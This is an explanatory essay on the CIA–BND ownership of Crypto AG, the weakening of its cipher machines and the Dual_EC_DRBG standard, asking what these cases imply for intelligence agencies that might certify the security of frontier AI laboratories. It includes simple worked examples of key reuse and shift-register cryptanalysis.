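# Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG: what they imply for intelligence agencies that certify AI laboratory security

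## What does it mean for an intelligence agency to vouch for security?

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company, which sold machines whose encryption they could break. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method of generating random numbers that became a United States standard in 2006. The US National Security Agency (NSA) edited the specification, and whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output.

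Both cases bear on the newer problem of checking security at frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. These laboratories hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Governments, customers and rival states may all want an expert body to check how well a laboratory guards them. Much of the relevant expertise sits in signals intelligence agencies, the state bodies that intercept and decrypt communications. An agency that did this checking would be vouching for the laboratory, since vouching is any act that leads others to trust the security of a product or an organisation. Agencies have vouched in several ways, some of them hidden from the people who relied on them.

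### One agency, two missions

Many signals intelligence agencies also protect their own government's systems. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* lists foreign signals intelligence alongside cybersecurity products and services, including the codes that secure American weapons. In 2008, while Dual_EC_DRBG was a standard, the NSA described these two roles as its "two national missions". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses, public bodies and individuals on cyber defence, describes itself as part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

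For most of the twentieth century the two missions seldom conflicted. *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan's essay on American signals intelligence, illustrates this with two machines of the Second World War. German forces used Enigma and American forces used SIGABA, so the Allies could break Enigma without weakening SIGABA. Today governments everywhere run the same operating systems, and terrorists carry the same phones as everyone else. A Windows flaw that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry may also let a foreign intelligence service into an American government department.

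Such a flaw is therefore valuable to each mission. Buchanan describes the choice the United States faces when it finds or buys a "zero day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The government can write code that exploits the flaw, or it can tell the maker, who can then repair it. Telling the maker protects friendly systems but gives up some access, though not all, because many targets are slow to install repairs. IPCO, the British oversight body for surveillance, likewise writes in *The Equities Process* that a flaw can harm the systems of the UK and its allies but can also help the intelligence services prevent a terrorist attack.

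Agencies have procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Under GCHQ's Equities Process, a technical panel, a board and finally the head of the NCSC review a decision to keep a flaw secret. IPCO, which has had a statutory duty to oversee the process since December 2022, says the test is whether secrecy brings a "clear and overriding national security benefit". The NCSC says openly that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find." The NSA's representative in the American process told FCW (2016), a government technology magazine, that the agency's defensive and signals intelligence directorates tried to agree on what to disclose, and that the director decided when they could not. Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that even the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

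People have long disputed whether one agency should hold both missions. After the leaks of NSA documents in 2013, President Obama appointed five advisers, among them a former deputy director of the CIA, to review American surveillance. In *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, Clarke, Morell and colleagues (2013) argued that shared technology had made the conflict worse. A military commander can order a unit to fix its equipment in secret, but nobody can give that order to the owners of millions of civilian computers, so the fix has to be public and adversaries learn of it too. Each repair therefore closes a way into adversaries' systems that the agency's own attackers could have used, and staff who have found a way into a system "may be reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access". The panel also noticed that managers tend to favour interception, because a success produces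 intelligence that reaches senior officials, while a year of steady defence produces little to show them. It recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department.

In February 2016, the surveillance policy blog emptywheel reported that the NSA would completely merge its offensive and defensive directorates, contrary to the recommendation of the President's Review Group (*NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation*, 2016).

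There is a serious case for keeping the missions together. Clarke and colleagues accepted that attacking systems teaches people to defend them, and vice versa, though they thought separate agencies could still collaborate. An NCSC official, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, argued that if the NCSC left GCHQ, the spies would go on looking for flaws, but the defenders would see fewer of them and have less say in how they were handled. That is plausible, although the official was defending his own institution. His argument also concerns what a government does with flaws its spies have already found. The American panel also worried that the outside experts it consulted did not trust the NSA's commitment to defence. For someone deciding whether to rely on an agency's word, the defenders' involvement in internal decisions is reassuring only if they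 sometimes win, and outsiders can rarely see when they do.

### Ciphers, keys and random numbers

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only the intended reader can recover it. Its algorithm is the fixed series of steps that the machine or program carries out. Its key is a secret value that the users choose and change, so the same algorithm gives different results for different users.

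Suppose the message is the string of bits 1011. The algorithm uses the key to produce a second string, say 0110. The sender adds the two strings bit by bit, under the rule that 1 + 1 gives 0, and transmits the result, 1101. The recipient has the same key, so he or she can produce the same second string, add it to 1101 and get 1011 back. An eavesdropper has only 1101, which could stand for any four-bit message.

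Real messages are longer than the key, so the algorithm has to stretch the key into a very long string that looks random. From the mid-1960s, makers of cipher machines turned to electronic shift registers to do this. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history of the Crypto AG affair by two researchers who advised the journalists investigating it, explains the simplest kind. The register is a row of bits, which the key fills at the start. At each step the row shifts left by one place, the bit that falls off the end becomes output, and the machine fills the gap on the right with the sum of bits from selected positions. Designers combine several such registers to make the output harder to predict. If a designer instead makes the output predictable to somebody with the right knowledge, that person can read the messages without the key. The agencies behind Crypto AG called an algorithm "readable"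 if they could break it and "unreadable" if it was secure against them.

A system makes its keys from unpredictable numbers produced by a random-number generator. A software generator is a calculation, so it has no real unpredictability of its own. It starts from a secret value, called its internal state, and updates that state as it runs. Anyone who learns the state at one moment can work out all later output, unless the system mixes in new unpredictable data. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a collection of research on the generator of that name, points out that an attacker who can predict secret random numbers can decrypt messages and forge authenticated ones. An excellent cipher, used correctly, doesn't prevent this, because the attacker has the key.

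### Backdoors and "nobody but us"

A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately puts into a system to get past its protection. An accidental flaw may be just as useful to an intruder, and it is often hard to tell the two apart from the outside.

Anyone who notices the crudest kind of backdoor can use it. If a machine accepts a trillion keys but in practice uses only a thousand, every competent codebreaker benefits. A mathematical backdoor can be more selective. Its designer picks constants that have a hidden relation to one another and keeps the number that describes the relation. Only someone who holds this number, called the trapdoor, can exploit the backdoor. Other people can read the whole published design and suspect that a trapdoor exists, but they have no practical way to calculate it. In *Nobody but us* (2014), Dave Aitel, a former NSA security scientist, listed seven ways of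 getting exclusive access to a system. The first was "keys only we have", with the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG as a prime example.

Exclusive access of this sort is called NOBUS, for "nobody but us". The term reflects the belief that only the agency that knows of a weakness can exploit it. Buchanan presents NOBUS as the American answer to the conflict between the two missions. The United States would secure communications against every form of interception except those too difficult, costly or inaccessible for anyone else. The belief can rest on a trapdoor or on greater resources. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of a flaw in encryption that takes "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement" to exploit. He said the agency had no ethical or legal duty to try to repair such a flaw and could try to use it.

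An agency that relies on a weakness only it can exploit has to be right about everyone else's abilities, and has to stay right. A rival may build the computers needed to exploit it. A trapdoor, or the code that exploits a flaw, may leak. In August 2016 a group called Shadow Brokers published fifteen hacking tools, which Healey (2016) concludes in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* were almost certainly the NSA's. Several appeared to rely on previously unknown flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that protected American companies among many others. A defender of NOBUS ("nobody but us"), writing on Lawfare, a website on national security law, replied that such examples prove only that particular versions of NOBUS failed. On this view, the proper question is how long exclusive access to a given system can last. That reasoning is fair, but it offers less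 comfort to the system's owner, who does not know that the agency has access and cannot check its estimate of how long that access will remain exclusive.

Another, simpler limit is that "us" means the agency and its government. A foreign ministry that bought a cipher machine whose messages the agency could read was exposed from the first day, however well the agency kept the secret.

### Four ways of vouching

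An agency vouches for a product most completely when it owns the company that sells it. The owner decides what the company makes, which version each customer gets, and what instructions for safe use go in the manual. Customers trust the firm's name without knowing that an agency is involved. The CIA and the BND each owned half of Crypto AG from June 1970 until the CIA became sole owner in 1994.

An agency can also influence an algorithm by advising its designer, without owning any of the company. At Crypto AG, the advice began before the ownership. Crypto Museum records that in March 1965 the NSA delivered a design for the company's first electronic machine whose encrypted messages it could read. The founder, Boris Hagelin, still owned the firm then and had a licensing agreement with the CIA. After the purchase, the American advice came through a cover company and the German advice through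 an advisory board supplied by the electronics firm Siemens. Crypto AG is therefore an example of both ownership and advice, and it would be hard to say how much of the damage ownership alone did.

An agency that writes a standard is further removed from the user. Many companies build the same public specification into their products, so whoever shapes it reaches customers of firms that the agency has never dealt with. One example is Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body, published in a 2006 standard. Buchanan reports that the NSA had become the "sole editor" of the specification, and he treats it as fact that the agency put a backdoor there. When NIST dropped the method in 2015, it mentioned only "concerns that it might contain a weakness". The claim that the NSA held the trapdoor is an inference, and its strength depends on both the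 mathematics and the documents.

Finally, an agency can assess a finished system that other people designed and built. If it then formally states that the system meets a specified level of security, it has certified the system. An agency in this role has not chosen the algorithm or the constants, but it learns about weaknesses through a thorough inspection and may gain access to parts of the system that outsiders never see. The obvious danger is that the agency finds a weakness and leaves it out of the report in order to use it later. Withholding a weakness requires no engineering and leaves no odd constant for a cryptographer to notice. However, the agency's own name is on the certificate, whereas Crypto AG's customers thought they were trusting a Swiss manufacturer and the users of Dual_EC_DRBG thought they were trusting NIST.

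Neither case is an example of this last role, in which an agency examines somebody else's work and reports on it. On Buchanan's account, the NSA helped shape the Dual_EC_DRBG specification, which the US government's programme for validating cryptography then accepted as sound, giving the method its credibility. At Crypto AG, the agencies were on the seller's side throughout.

Certifying a frontier AI laboratory would mean assessing a sprawling, finished system that includes staff and buildings as well as software. An executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA a different task, which according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) is to benchmark the cyber capabilities of AI models. Such a benchmark measures what a model can do, not how hard it would be to steal. Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG, the two best-known precedents for distrust,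 by contrast concern agencies that shaped a product before anyone relied on it. How much can a laboratory, or a government that depends on one, learn from them about an agency that inspects and vouches for what others have built?

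## How did the CIA and the BND come to own Crypto AG, and who knew?

The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in June 1970. American officials had by then spent twenty years trying to control what the company sold, first through an unwritten understanding with its founder, Boris Hagelin, and later through a paid licence. Few people learned of the purchase, and some of those who helped arrange it did not know who they were working for.

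### The leaked histories

Most of the detail comes from two secret histories. The CIA's internal historical branch finished the first in 2004, a 96-page account titled *MINERVA* after the company's code name. German intelligence officials compiled the second, an oral history, in 2008. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained both and published their findings with the Swiss broadcaster SRF in February 2020. The Post's reporters read all the documents, but their source allowed them to publish only excerpts, according to their article, which also appeared in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The CIA and the BND declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine.

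Firmer confirmation came from GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, which obtained its own copy of the CIA history. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee reported that it had no doubt the document was authentic. It also found that the passages on Switzerland were often vague and sometimes provably wrong, and suspected that the American writers knew little about the country. Crypto Museum found another error in the history, which has Peter Jenks, an NSA cipher designer, dying of cancer in 1979. He left the agency that year and died ten years later.

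Errors like these barely affect the main story. A bigger problem is that the writers worked for the agencies that ran the operation, and they regarded it as a triumph, so their claims about its value need more caution than their account of who owned the shares. The ownership account has separate support, because Swiss intelligence had learned from its own sources by late 1993 that the American and German services owned the firm.

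The NSA has also released papers covering the 1950s. Kornbluh (2020), in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, counts some 7,600 documents on the career of William Friedman, the American cryptologist who dealt with Hagelin. The NSA censored the letters between the two men. The remaining text shows that they had an arrangement but omits most of its terms. Kornbluh, an analyst at a research centre that campaigns for declassification, urged the CIA to publish its history as well. The CIA had still not done so at the end of 2020, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a post on the intelligence blog Electrospaces.

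### A handshake, then a licence

Hagelin, a Swedish engineer born in the Russian Empire, owed his fortune to the American army. During the Second World War, the army adopted his portable cipher machine as the M-209, and a typewriter factory in Syracuse, New York, built about 140,000 of them. Friedman, who later became the NSA's chief cryptologist, met Hagelin in 1937, and they were friends for the next thirty years. After visiting Hagelin's factory in 1946, Friedman warned that if the machines kept improving, American codebreakers would sooner or later find foreign messages much harder to solve.

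Most countries used Hagelin equipment at the time, and the Americans could read messages encrypted with it. Hagelin's next series, the CX machines, threatened to end that. In January 1950 Friedman offered Hagelin a deal in Washington. Hagelin would sell only machines whose messages the Americans could read, the CIA would control sales of the CX series, and he would receive $700,000 and a monthly consultancy fee. A committee of the Armed Forces Security Agency, the NSA's predecessor, turned the plan down because its members did not trust Hagelin. Friedman tried again in June 1951 and failed.

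Hagelin nevertheless behaved as if he had a deal. He told the Americans who his customers were, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. The Daily Herald dates the agreement to a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1951, where he and Friedman shook hands on it. Crypto Museum describes a looser arrangement, which the parties reviewed in 1953, 1955 and 1957 but never wrote down. In 1953 they also agreed that the United States would have first refusal if Hagelin sold his company. He had by then moved it to Switzerland to escape Swedish taxes and export rules.

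Hagelin was sincerely loyal to America, but he also had commercial reasons to cooperate. He hoped for more American orders, and the Americans could wreck his business by selling off surplus M-209s. Even so, he did not fully keep to the understanding. In 1957, with unsold CX machines piling up, he secretly sold 347 of them to countries that the Americans did not want to have them.

The CIA then tried to buy the company for $2 million. In 1959 accountants concluded that it was worth less, and the NSA, where opinion was evenly split, withdrew its support. The CIA settled for a written licence, signed on 10 November 1960, and Hagelin remained the owner. He could sell anything to NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden, and a chart attached to the agreement listed what other countries could buy. Crypto Museum puts his compensation at $600,000 for lost sales plus $75,000 a year, while the Daily Herald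 gives $855,000 and $70,000. The CIA channelled the money through a Swiss company called Pan European Corporation.

Intelligence officers call this a denial operation because it keeps good equipment from chosen countries. In 1963 the NSA asked for tighter restrictions, and the CIA paid Hagelin for the extra sales he would lose. The NSA's 1965 design, which produced messages the agency could read, changed the relationship more deeply because Hagelin's firm could now offer new machines to the customers it had denied its strongest ones.

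### The purchase of 1970

Hagelin was by then in his seventies, and CIA officers worried about what would happen when he retired or died. The obvious heir was his son Bo, who sold machines for the company in the Americas. Father and son barely spoke to each other, and the CIA feared that Bo might expose the arrangement if he discovered it. Nobody told him about the sale. He died in a car crash in November 1970, five months after the sale, and the Daily Herald reports no sign of foul play.

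The push to buy Crypto AG came from Europe. In January 1967 an official of the French cipher bureau offered to buy the company for the French and West German governments. Hagelin immediately reported the offer to his CIA case officer, and two years of hesitation followed. In March 1969 the NSA told the Germans that it was not interested. It reconsidered in September, when Hagelin reported that the Germans wanted to go ahead. The Americans insisted on excluding the French.

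The BND could not pay its share from its operating budget and was reluctant to tell politicians about the deal, so it asked Siemens to put up the money and become half-owner. Siemens agreed at first but backed out in December 1969. The BND then briefed the chancellor's intelligence coordinator, who was delighted and found the money. So at least one senior official outside the German secret services knew of the plan before the sale.

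On 4 June 1970 Hagelin sold the company for 25 million Swiss francs, payable in three instalments. The price in dollars was about $7 million according to Crypto Museum, but $5.75 million according to the Daily Herald. The BND transferred half the shares to the CIA in a memorandum of 12 June.

To reduce his taxes, Hagelin had already made Crypto AG's ownership hard to trace. The company belonged to a Liechtenstein holding entity, the Anstalt Europaeische Handelsgesellschaft, whose official owner was a second Liechtenstein entity set up by the law firm Marxer and Goop. The second entity had signed away its rights in a document that left the new owner's name blank. Nobody ever filled in the name, so whoever held the document owned the holding entity and, through it, Crypto AG. Bearer shares work the same way, since they belong to whoever holds them and no register records the owner's name.

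In 1970 Hagelin's foundation sold its rights in this paper to Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft, a German trustee company. The trustee passed the paper to the Bundesvermögensverwaltung, a West German government property office that the BND often used for secret transactions. The property office gave it to the BND, which then shared ownership with the CIA. According to Crypto Museum's reconstruction, each party knew only about the next one in the chain.

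| Participant | Apparent owner, from its point of view | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Marxer and Goop, the Liechtenstein law firm | The German trustee company | That the BND was behind the purchase |
| Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft, the trustee | The government property office | That the office was a front for the BND |
| The government property office | The BND | That the CIA owned half |

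The trustee or the lawyers could therefore be honest but wrong when they answered questions. Usually the lawyers gave no answer, because law firms do not discuss their clients' affairs. The BND history, which the Daily Herald quotes, describes the law firm's annual pay as "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance".

The company had a new board of directors, but only one director, Sture Nyberg, who ran the firm from day to day, knew of the CIA's involvement. The CIA and the BND made the important decisions at private conferences. The BND kept the accounts and gave the CIA its share of the profits in cash, in an underground car park.

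### Siemens, Motorola and Intercom Associates

Crypto AG's engineers did not know who owned the company, so the agencies needed a plausible reason for outsiders to keep telling them which ciphers to use. The Siemens advisory board provided that reason. Crypto AG paid five per cent of its sales for the board's services, and West Germany's cipher authority could influence designs through it. If anyone challenged the official ownership, Siemens could claim to be the owner, which would sound credible because its people were already so involved. The partners planned to tell even the French and Swedish intelligence services that Siemens had bought the firm. In 1976 a Siemens manager, Heinz Wagner, took over as chief executive. He had no experience of cryptography, and the NSA had trained him the previous autumn.

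The American counterpart was Intercom Associates, a CIA cover company that posed as a consultancy. CIA and NSA staff used its name when they advised Crypto AG. One of them was Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptologist whom former employees remembered as a frequent visitor. The partners brought in Motorola in 1974, when they needed a company that could build a cipher machine around a microprocessor. The NSA wrote the algorithm and Motorola put it into the machine. Motorola's chief executive, Bob Galvin, knew that the CIA and the NSA were supplying the designs, but the agencies let him believe that Siemens owned Crypto AG.

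Other governments knew more than the company's own staff. The Americans briefed GCHQ and shared the resulting intelligence with it. At first they hid this from the Germans, who found out in 1973 and were badly shaken. Crypto Museum assumes that Hagelin, Nyberg and later the company's chief mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, each kept Swedish intelligence informed. Widman, who arrived around 1980, agreed to work for the operation only if he could share its technical secrets with the Swedes. The French had tried to buy the company and could guess what had happened. About once a decade they asked to join the operation, and the Germans refused.

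Most of the employees, more than 250 by the mid-1970s, knew none of this. Some became suspicious when managers replaced their algorithms with weaker ones from outside. After leaving in 1977, the company's former head of research, Peter Frutiger, correctly told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and ordered the weaknesses. It is less clear how he knew. In 2020 he said that he had knowingly worked with the CIA and the NSA and had resigned for reasons of conscience, but according to Crypto Museum, Wagner dismissed him for strengthening a device used by the Syrian army. The police inquiry led to no prosecution.

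### The arrest of Hans Bühler

On 14 March 1992 Hans Bühler, Crypto AG's top salesman, flew to Tehran, expecting to stay six days. Iran had been one of the company's most loyal customers. The Iranians arrested him for spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol. They never mentioned rigged machines. The CIA came to believe that they had taken him to bargain for an Iranian held in Switzerland over the murder of a former Iranian prime minister.

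The Iranians set bail at $1 million, which the company could not afford. The BND was willing to pay if the CIA contributed half. The CIA agreed on 6 October, but the White House overruled it the next day. The BND therefore paid the full amount, through the same government property office that had handled the purchase. Bühler reached Zürich on 5 January 1993. He was traumatised and believed the company had done too little to get him out.

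In March 1993 the chief executive, Michael Grupe, fired Bühler. Both agencies opposed this because they wanted to keep him close. Bühler contacted Frutiger and talked to journalists, and in March 1994 he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND, not Siemens, was behind the company. The Swiss journalist Res Strehle published a book about the affair at about the same time. No one had ever told Bühler who owned Crypto AG. His arrest appears to have had nothing to do with the company's ciphers, but it did more than any other event to expose the secret.

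The federal police reopened the question, and between March and November 1994 they interviewed Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Two witnesses could describe alleged tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. Examining the machines produced no proof. GPDel records that the police traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital. In their final report, in May 1995, the police conceded that they had not identified the true owners.

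### The BND leaves

The Germans had been growing uneasy before Bühler's arrest. They disliked how willing the Americans were to spy on allies, including NATO members such as Italy, Spain and Turkey, and Germany had its own obligations to its European partners. Money also mattered more to the BND than to the CIA. In the early years the BND had used its share of Crypto AG's profits to finance other operations, but by the end of the 1980s there were no profits left and the owners expected to have to fund the company themselves. The Bühler affair added a serious risk of exposure.

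In May 1993 the president of the BND told the American intelligence chief, James Woolsey, that changes were unavoidable. The two sides signed a separation agreement in December. The CIA paid $12 million in advance. An appraisal in February 1994 valued the shares at $17.1 million, and on 30 June the CIA paid the balance and took the BND's bearer shares. The trustee company gave up its role, and the CIA found a replacement, which Crypto Museum identifies only by the code name SOCRATES.

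Accounts differ on what the Germans received afterwards. The agreement promised them a continuing share of the intelligence, and the CIA maintains that it kept its word. A BND officer said that the Americans altered some of the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer break them, and that only Swedish help kept the BND from losing its access. The published material is not enough to establish which account is right. Widman, who retired in January 1995, had doubts about sole American ownership because he thought that joint ownership had kept both agencies honest.

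### Press reports and denials

On 10 December 1995 the Baltimore Sun described Mackebee's visits and connected her with Intercom Associates. It had obtained the minutes of a meeting at Motorola in August 1975, which listed her alongside a CIA man and three people from Crypto AG. Grupe blamed disgruntled employees and dismissed the rest as "pure invention". The minutes were good evidence that the NSA was involved in the company's designs, but they did not show who owned the company.

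In 1996 a former employee, speaking under a false name, told Der Spiegel that Mackebee had insisted on particular algorithms and that the German cipher authority had supplied others. In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen wrote in CovertAction Quarterly about Siemens's advisory role. He was right to be suspicious of it, though he misunderstood how most of the machines' weaknesses worked.

In July 1997, at Crypto AG's request, the federal police sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive inquiry, which it could use in its defence. Grupe's successor, Armin Huber, later argued in a press statement that no third party could be involved because a Liechtenstein holding owned Crypto AG. In fact, that holding concealed the company's real owners.

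### What Swiss intelligence knew

While the federal police were trying to find out who owned Crypto AG, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service already knew. From the autumn of 1993 the service, then part of the military, had reliable information that American and German services owned the company. It also knew that Crypto AG exported weak machines alongside strong ones. GPDel established this from operational files that the service had kept in a converted wartime bunker.

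The service decided to learn to break the weak machines itself, and collected customer lists and technical details of their ciphers. After it became a civilian office in 2001, it could keep getting this information only because the Americans consented. GPDel concluded that the two sides were by then cooperating, and that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. The service's leaders denied any such cooperation. GPDel called that position legally wrong, and noted that it had given them an excuse not to inform their superiors.

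Switzerland gained the ability to decrypt foreign messages and expertise to trade with other services. That expertise also helped the Swiss look for weak ciphers in equipment they bought. GPDel knew of specific cases in which the army and other authorities had benefited greatly, though it did not describe them. It was satisfied that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, but another Swiss company had, and that company's customers included the intelligence services. SRF identified the company as Omnisec, which, according to Crypto Museum, the CIA also owned.

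Inside the service, only the head and one or two others knew about Crypto AG at any time. They kept it from several people with a strong claim to be told:

- **The federal police.** During the Bühler inquiry, the service told them it had no indication that foreign intelligence was behind the company, which was untrue.
- **Ministers.** In March 1994 the service sent a note on the affair to the military minister, Kaspar Villiger, that left out the real owners. No later defence minister learned of them until Viola Amherd in 2019.
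- **Parliament.** GPDel held briefings on cryptology in 2007 and 2009. In 2007 a fact sheet told it that many manufacturers built in weaknesses under American influence, but nobody mentioned that a Swiss firm was doing so with the service's knowledge.

According to the CIA history, Georg Stucky, a member of parliament on Crypto AG's board, told Villiger who owned the company. Villiger told GPDel that he had probably talked to Stucky about the company but did not remember hearing about the ownership or the operation. Stucky denied having known who the owners were. Other files show that the company's managers believed the conversation had taken place. GPDel could not establish whether it had, and the CIA's historians may have just written down what the managers told them.

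The secrecy continued after the people who began it were gone. In 2017 staff gave Markus Seiler, the director of the new combined intelligence service, clear information about the case and suggested what he might do, but he declined to accept a written note. His successor, Jean-Philippe Gaudin, received similar information in spring 2019 and ordered a review before he knew that journalists were working on the story.

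GPDel accepted that the law allowed Swiss intelligence to use a company jointly with a foreign service. It objected that the service had put its access to intelligence and its good relations with the Americans ahead of a police investigation, a choice only politicians had the authority to make. In its reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Bundesrat (the Swiss government) agreed that the operation had produced useful intelligence and that the service should have informed ministers and parliament. It rejected most of the other criticism, including the charge that it had failed to grasp the political importance of the case. It argued that the means of political control were adequate and that the fault lay with officials who meant to avoid them. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that those means did not bring the operation to light in more than 25 years.

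The Bundesrat also quoted from the federal prosecutor's order closing a criminal case over the exports. The prosecutor too accepted the central allegation that Crypto AG had exported machines with weaknesses that let informed intelligence services break the encryption, and found a sufficient legal basis for the Swiss cooperation from 2002 onwards.

### The sale, the exposure and the people deceived

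By the 2000s strong encryption was cheap and widely available as software, so a company that made encryption machines was worth less to the CIA. In 2018 the owners broke up Crypto AG. A group of managers took over the Swiss government business, now called CyOne, and a Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, bought the brand and the international business. Current and former officials told the Post that the CIA had owned Crypto AG until then. The CIA history ends in 1995, so it doesn't cover the later years, but GPDel's findings about American consent after 2001 are consistent with the officials' account.

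The Post, ZDF and SRF broke the story on 11 February 2020. Linde said he had known nothing about the CIA and felt betrayed. The Swiss authorities had already suspended his company's general export licence in December 2019, knowing the reports were coming. In July 2020 the company announced it would lay off 83 of its 85 staff. GPDel judged the suspension unjustified, but the Bundesrat defended it as a way of checking what left the country.

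Those who ran the operation have defended it by pointing to the intelligence it produced. "Do I have any qualms? Zero," said Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the NSA and deputy director of the CIA, who called it a very valuable source on large parts of the world. According to the leaked papers, Crypto AG machines accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded at times in the 1980s. The operation let the Americans monitor Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis of 1979 and pass intelligence about Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War.

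Inman's argument is about the value of the intelligence to American policymakers, but the employees complain about how they and the clients were treated. Juerg Spoerndli, an engineer who spent 16 years at the company, told the reporters that he had thought he was making something secure: "And then you realize that you cheated these clients." Salesmen and technicians carried the machines into countries that might have punished them as spies, and nobody had given them the chance to refuse. Kornbluh also asks what the agencies did with what they read. South American military governments used the machines while their secret police hunted opponents across borders. He wants the decrypted messages released because they may show what happened to people who disappeared, and why American officials failed to prevent the murder of the Chilean exile Orlando Letelier in Washington in 1976.

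## How were the machines weakened, and why did customers and inspectors miss it?

Crypto AG's machines encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, but customers could not easily tell how much work a codebreaker would need to read them without the key. The Americans first exploited this by deciding which countries could buy the stronger models. From the mid-1960s, the NSA also designed ciphers for the company that looked strong but that the agency could break.

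### Weaker models and misleading manuals

Hagelin's two main machines of the 1950s, the C-52 and the CX-52, shared many parts. Each had a set of wheels with pins around the rim, and the arrangement of the pins determined how far the machine shifted each letter along the alphabet. The wheels turned after every letter, so the next letter got a different shift. The C-52's wheels turned in a regular pattern, while the CX-52's advanced by irregular steps, which made their pattern much harder to reconstruct. According to Crypto Museum, the company called the C-52 a "Class 1" machine and the CX-52 a "Class 2", and the general assumption was that the NSA could easily break Class 1. Crypto Museum also reports that countries on the American list of denied customers could have the C-52 but not the CX-52.

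At first the NSA would not show Hagelin the list because it would have revealed the agency's targets, Crypto Museum reports. He assumed that he could sell freely in Latin America. When the NSA admitted in 1960 that it was very sensitive about sales there, he stopped supplying secure machines to the region and persuaded Brazil to exchange some of its own. Brazil gave up a version of the CX-52 that used one-time tape, a random key as long as the message, which is unbreakable if used properly. In return it got a readable model, one whose messages the NSA could decrypt. The CIA also paid the company $10,000 a year to pursue unprofitable sales in countries where the NSA wanted readable machines in use. By 1969, according to Crypto Museum, only Argentina still had a machine that could withstand attack, though this presumably refers only to the denied countries.

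In 1963 the two American agencies agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would understand secure operation differently. This could weaken a customer's encryption, because the CX-52's strength depended on how the customer set it up. Some settings gave the machine a short cycle, so its wheels soon returned to their starting positions and it repeated the same series of shifts. For this reason, the US Army and NATO never adopted the CX-52.

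A codebreaker can cancel out a key that is used more than once. Suppose a machine adds the same four key bits, 0110, to two different texts, without carrying. The text 1011 becomes 1101, and the text 0011 becomes 0101. Anyone who adds the two encrypted texts together in the same way gets 1000, which is also the sum of the two original texts. This leaves two stretches of ordinary language added together, which a patient codebreaker can separate by trying likely words. A government that followed a misleading manual could have sent insecure messages on a sound machine, and an inspector who took the machine apart would have found nothing wrong.

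### The CX-52M

In 1965 Peter Jenks, the NSA cipher designer, fixed the short-cycle problem in a way that helped the agency. His modified machine, the CX-52M, always produced a long cycle. Crypto AG advertised it as the more secure version, and customers ordered many. But its wheels now only appeared to move randomly, and Hagelin kept quiet even though he knew Jenks could predict their movement well enough to attack the cipher.

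An informed customer would have worried about a short cycle, and the new machine's cycle was longer. But a long cycle does not guarantee security. A counter that runs through every 40-bit number in order takes about a trillion steps to repeat, yet anyone who has seen two of the numbers can guess the next.

### How eight bits give away a shift register

Electronic machines replaced the wheels with shift registers. At each step, a register outputs its leftmost bit, shifts the others left, and fills the empty place on the right with a sum of selected bits. The example below is an illustration and is not based on the NSA's actual design.

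Suppose a register has four places and a codebreaker does not know which of them feed the new bit, but does know how a message begins, perhaps because every telegram from a certain embassy opens with the same greeting. Adding the greeting to its encrypted form, bit by bit, gives the register's output. This is a known-plaintext attack, which requires having some of the message in both plain and encrypted form. In this example, the eight bits of output are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

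The places are labelled a, b, c and d from left to right, and each has the value 1 if it feeds the new bit and 0 if it does not. The first four bits of output are the register's starting contents. Each later bit is the sum of the bits that the rule selects from the previous four, so it determines one of the unknown values.

| Bits in the register | New bit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 | 1 | a = 1 |
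| 0 0 0 1 | 0 | d = 0 |
| 0 0 1 0 | 0 | c = 0 |
| 0 1 0 0 | 1 | b = 1 |

The rule is therefore to add the two leftmost bits. The register now holds 1001, so the next bit is 1 + 0 = 1. The register then holds 0011, so the bit after that is 0 + 0 = 0. Continuing in this way, the codebreaker gets 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 as the next seven bits. The register then returns to 1000 and the output repeats, so eight bits were enough to work out all the rest.

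Making the register longer hardly helps. The codebreaker needs twice as many bits of output as the register has places, so 200 bits, or 40 letters in five-bit teleprinter code, are enough for a register with 100 places.

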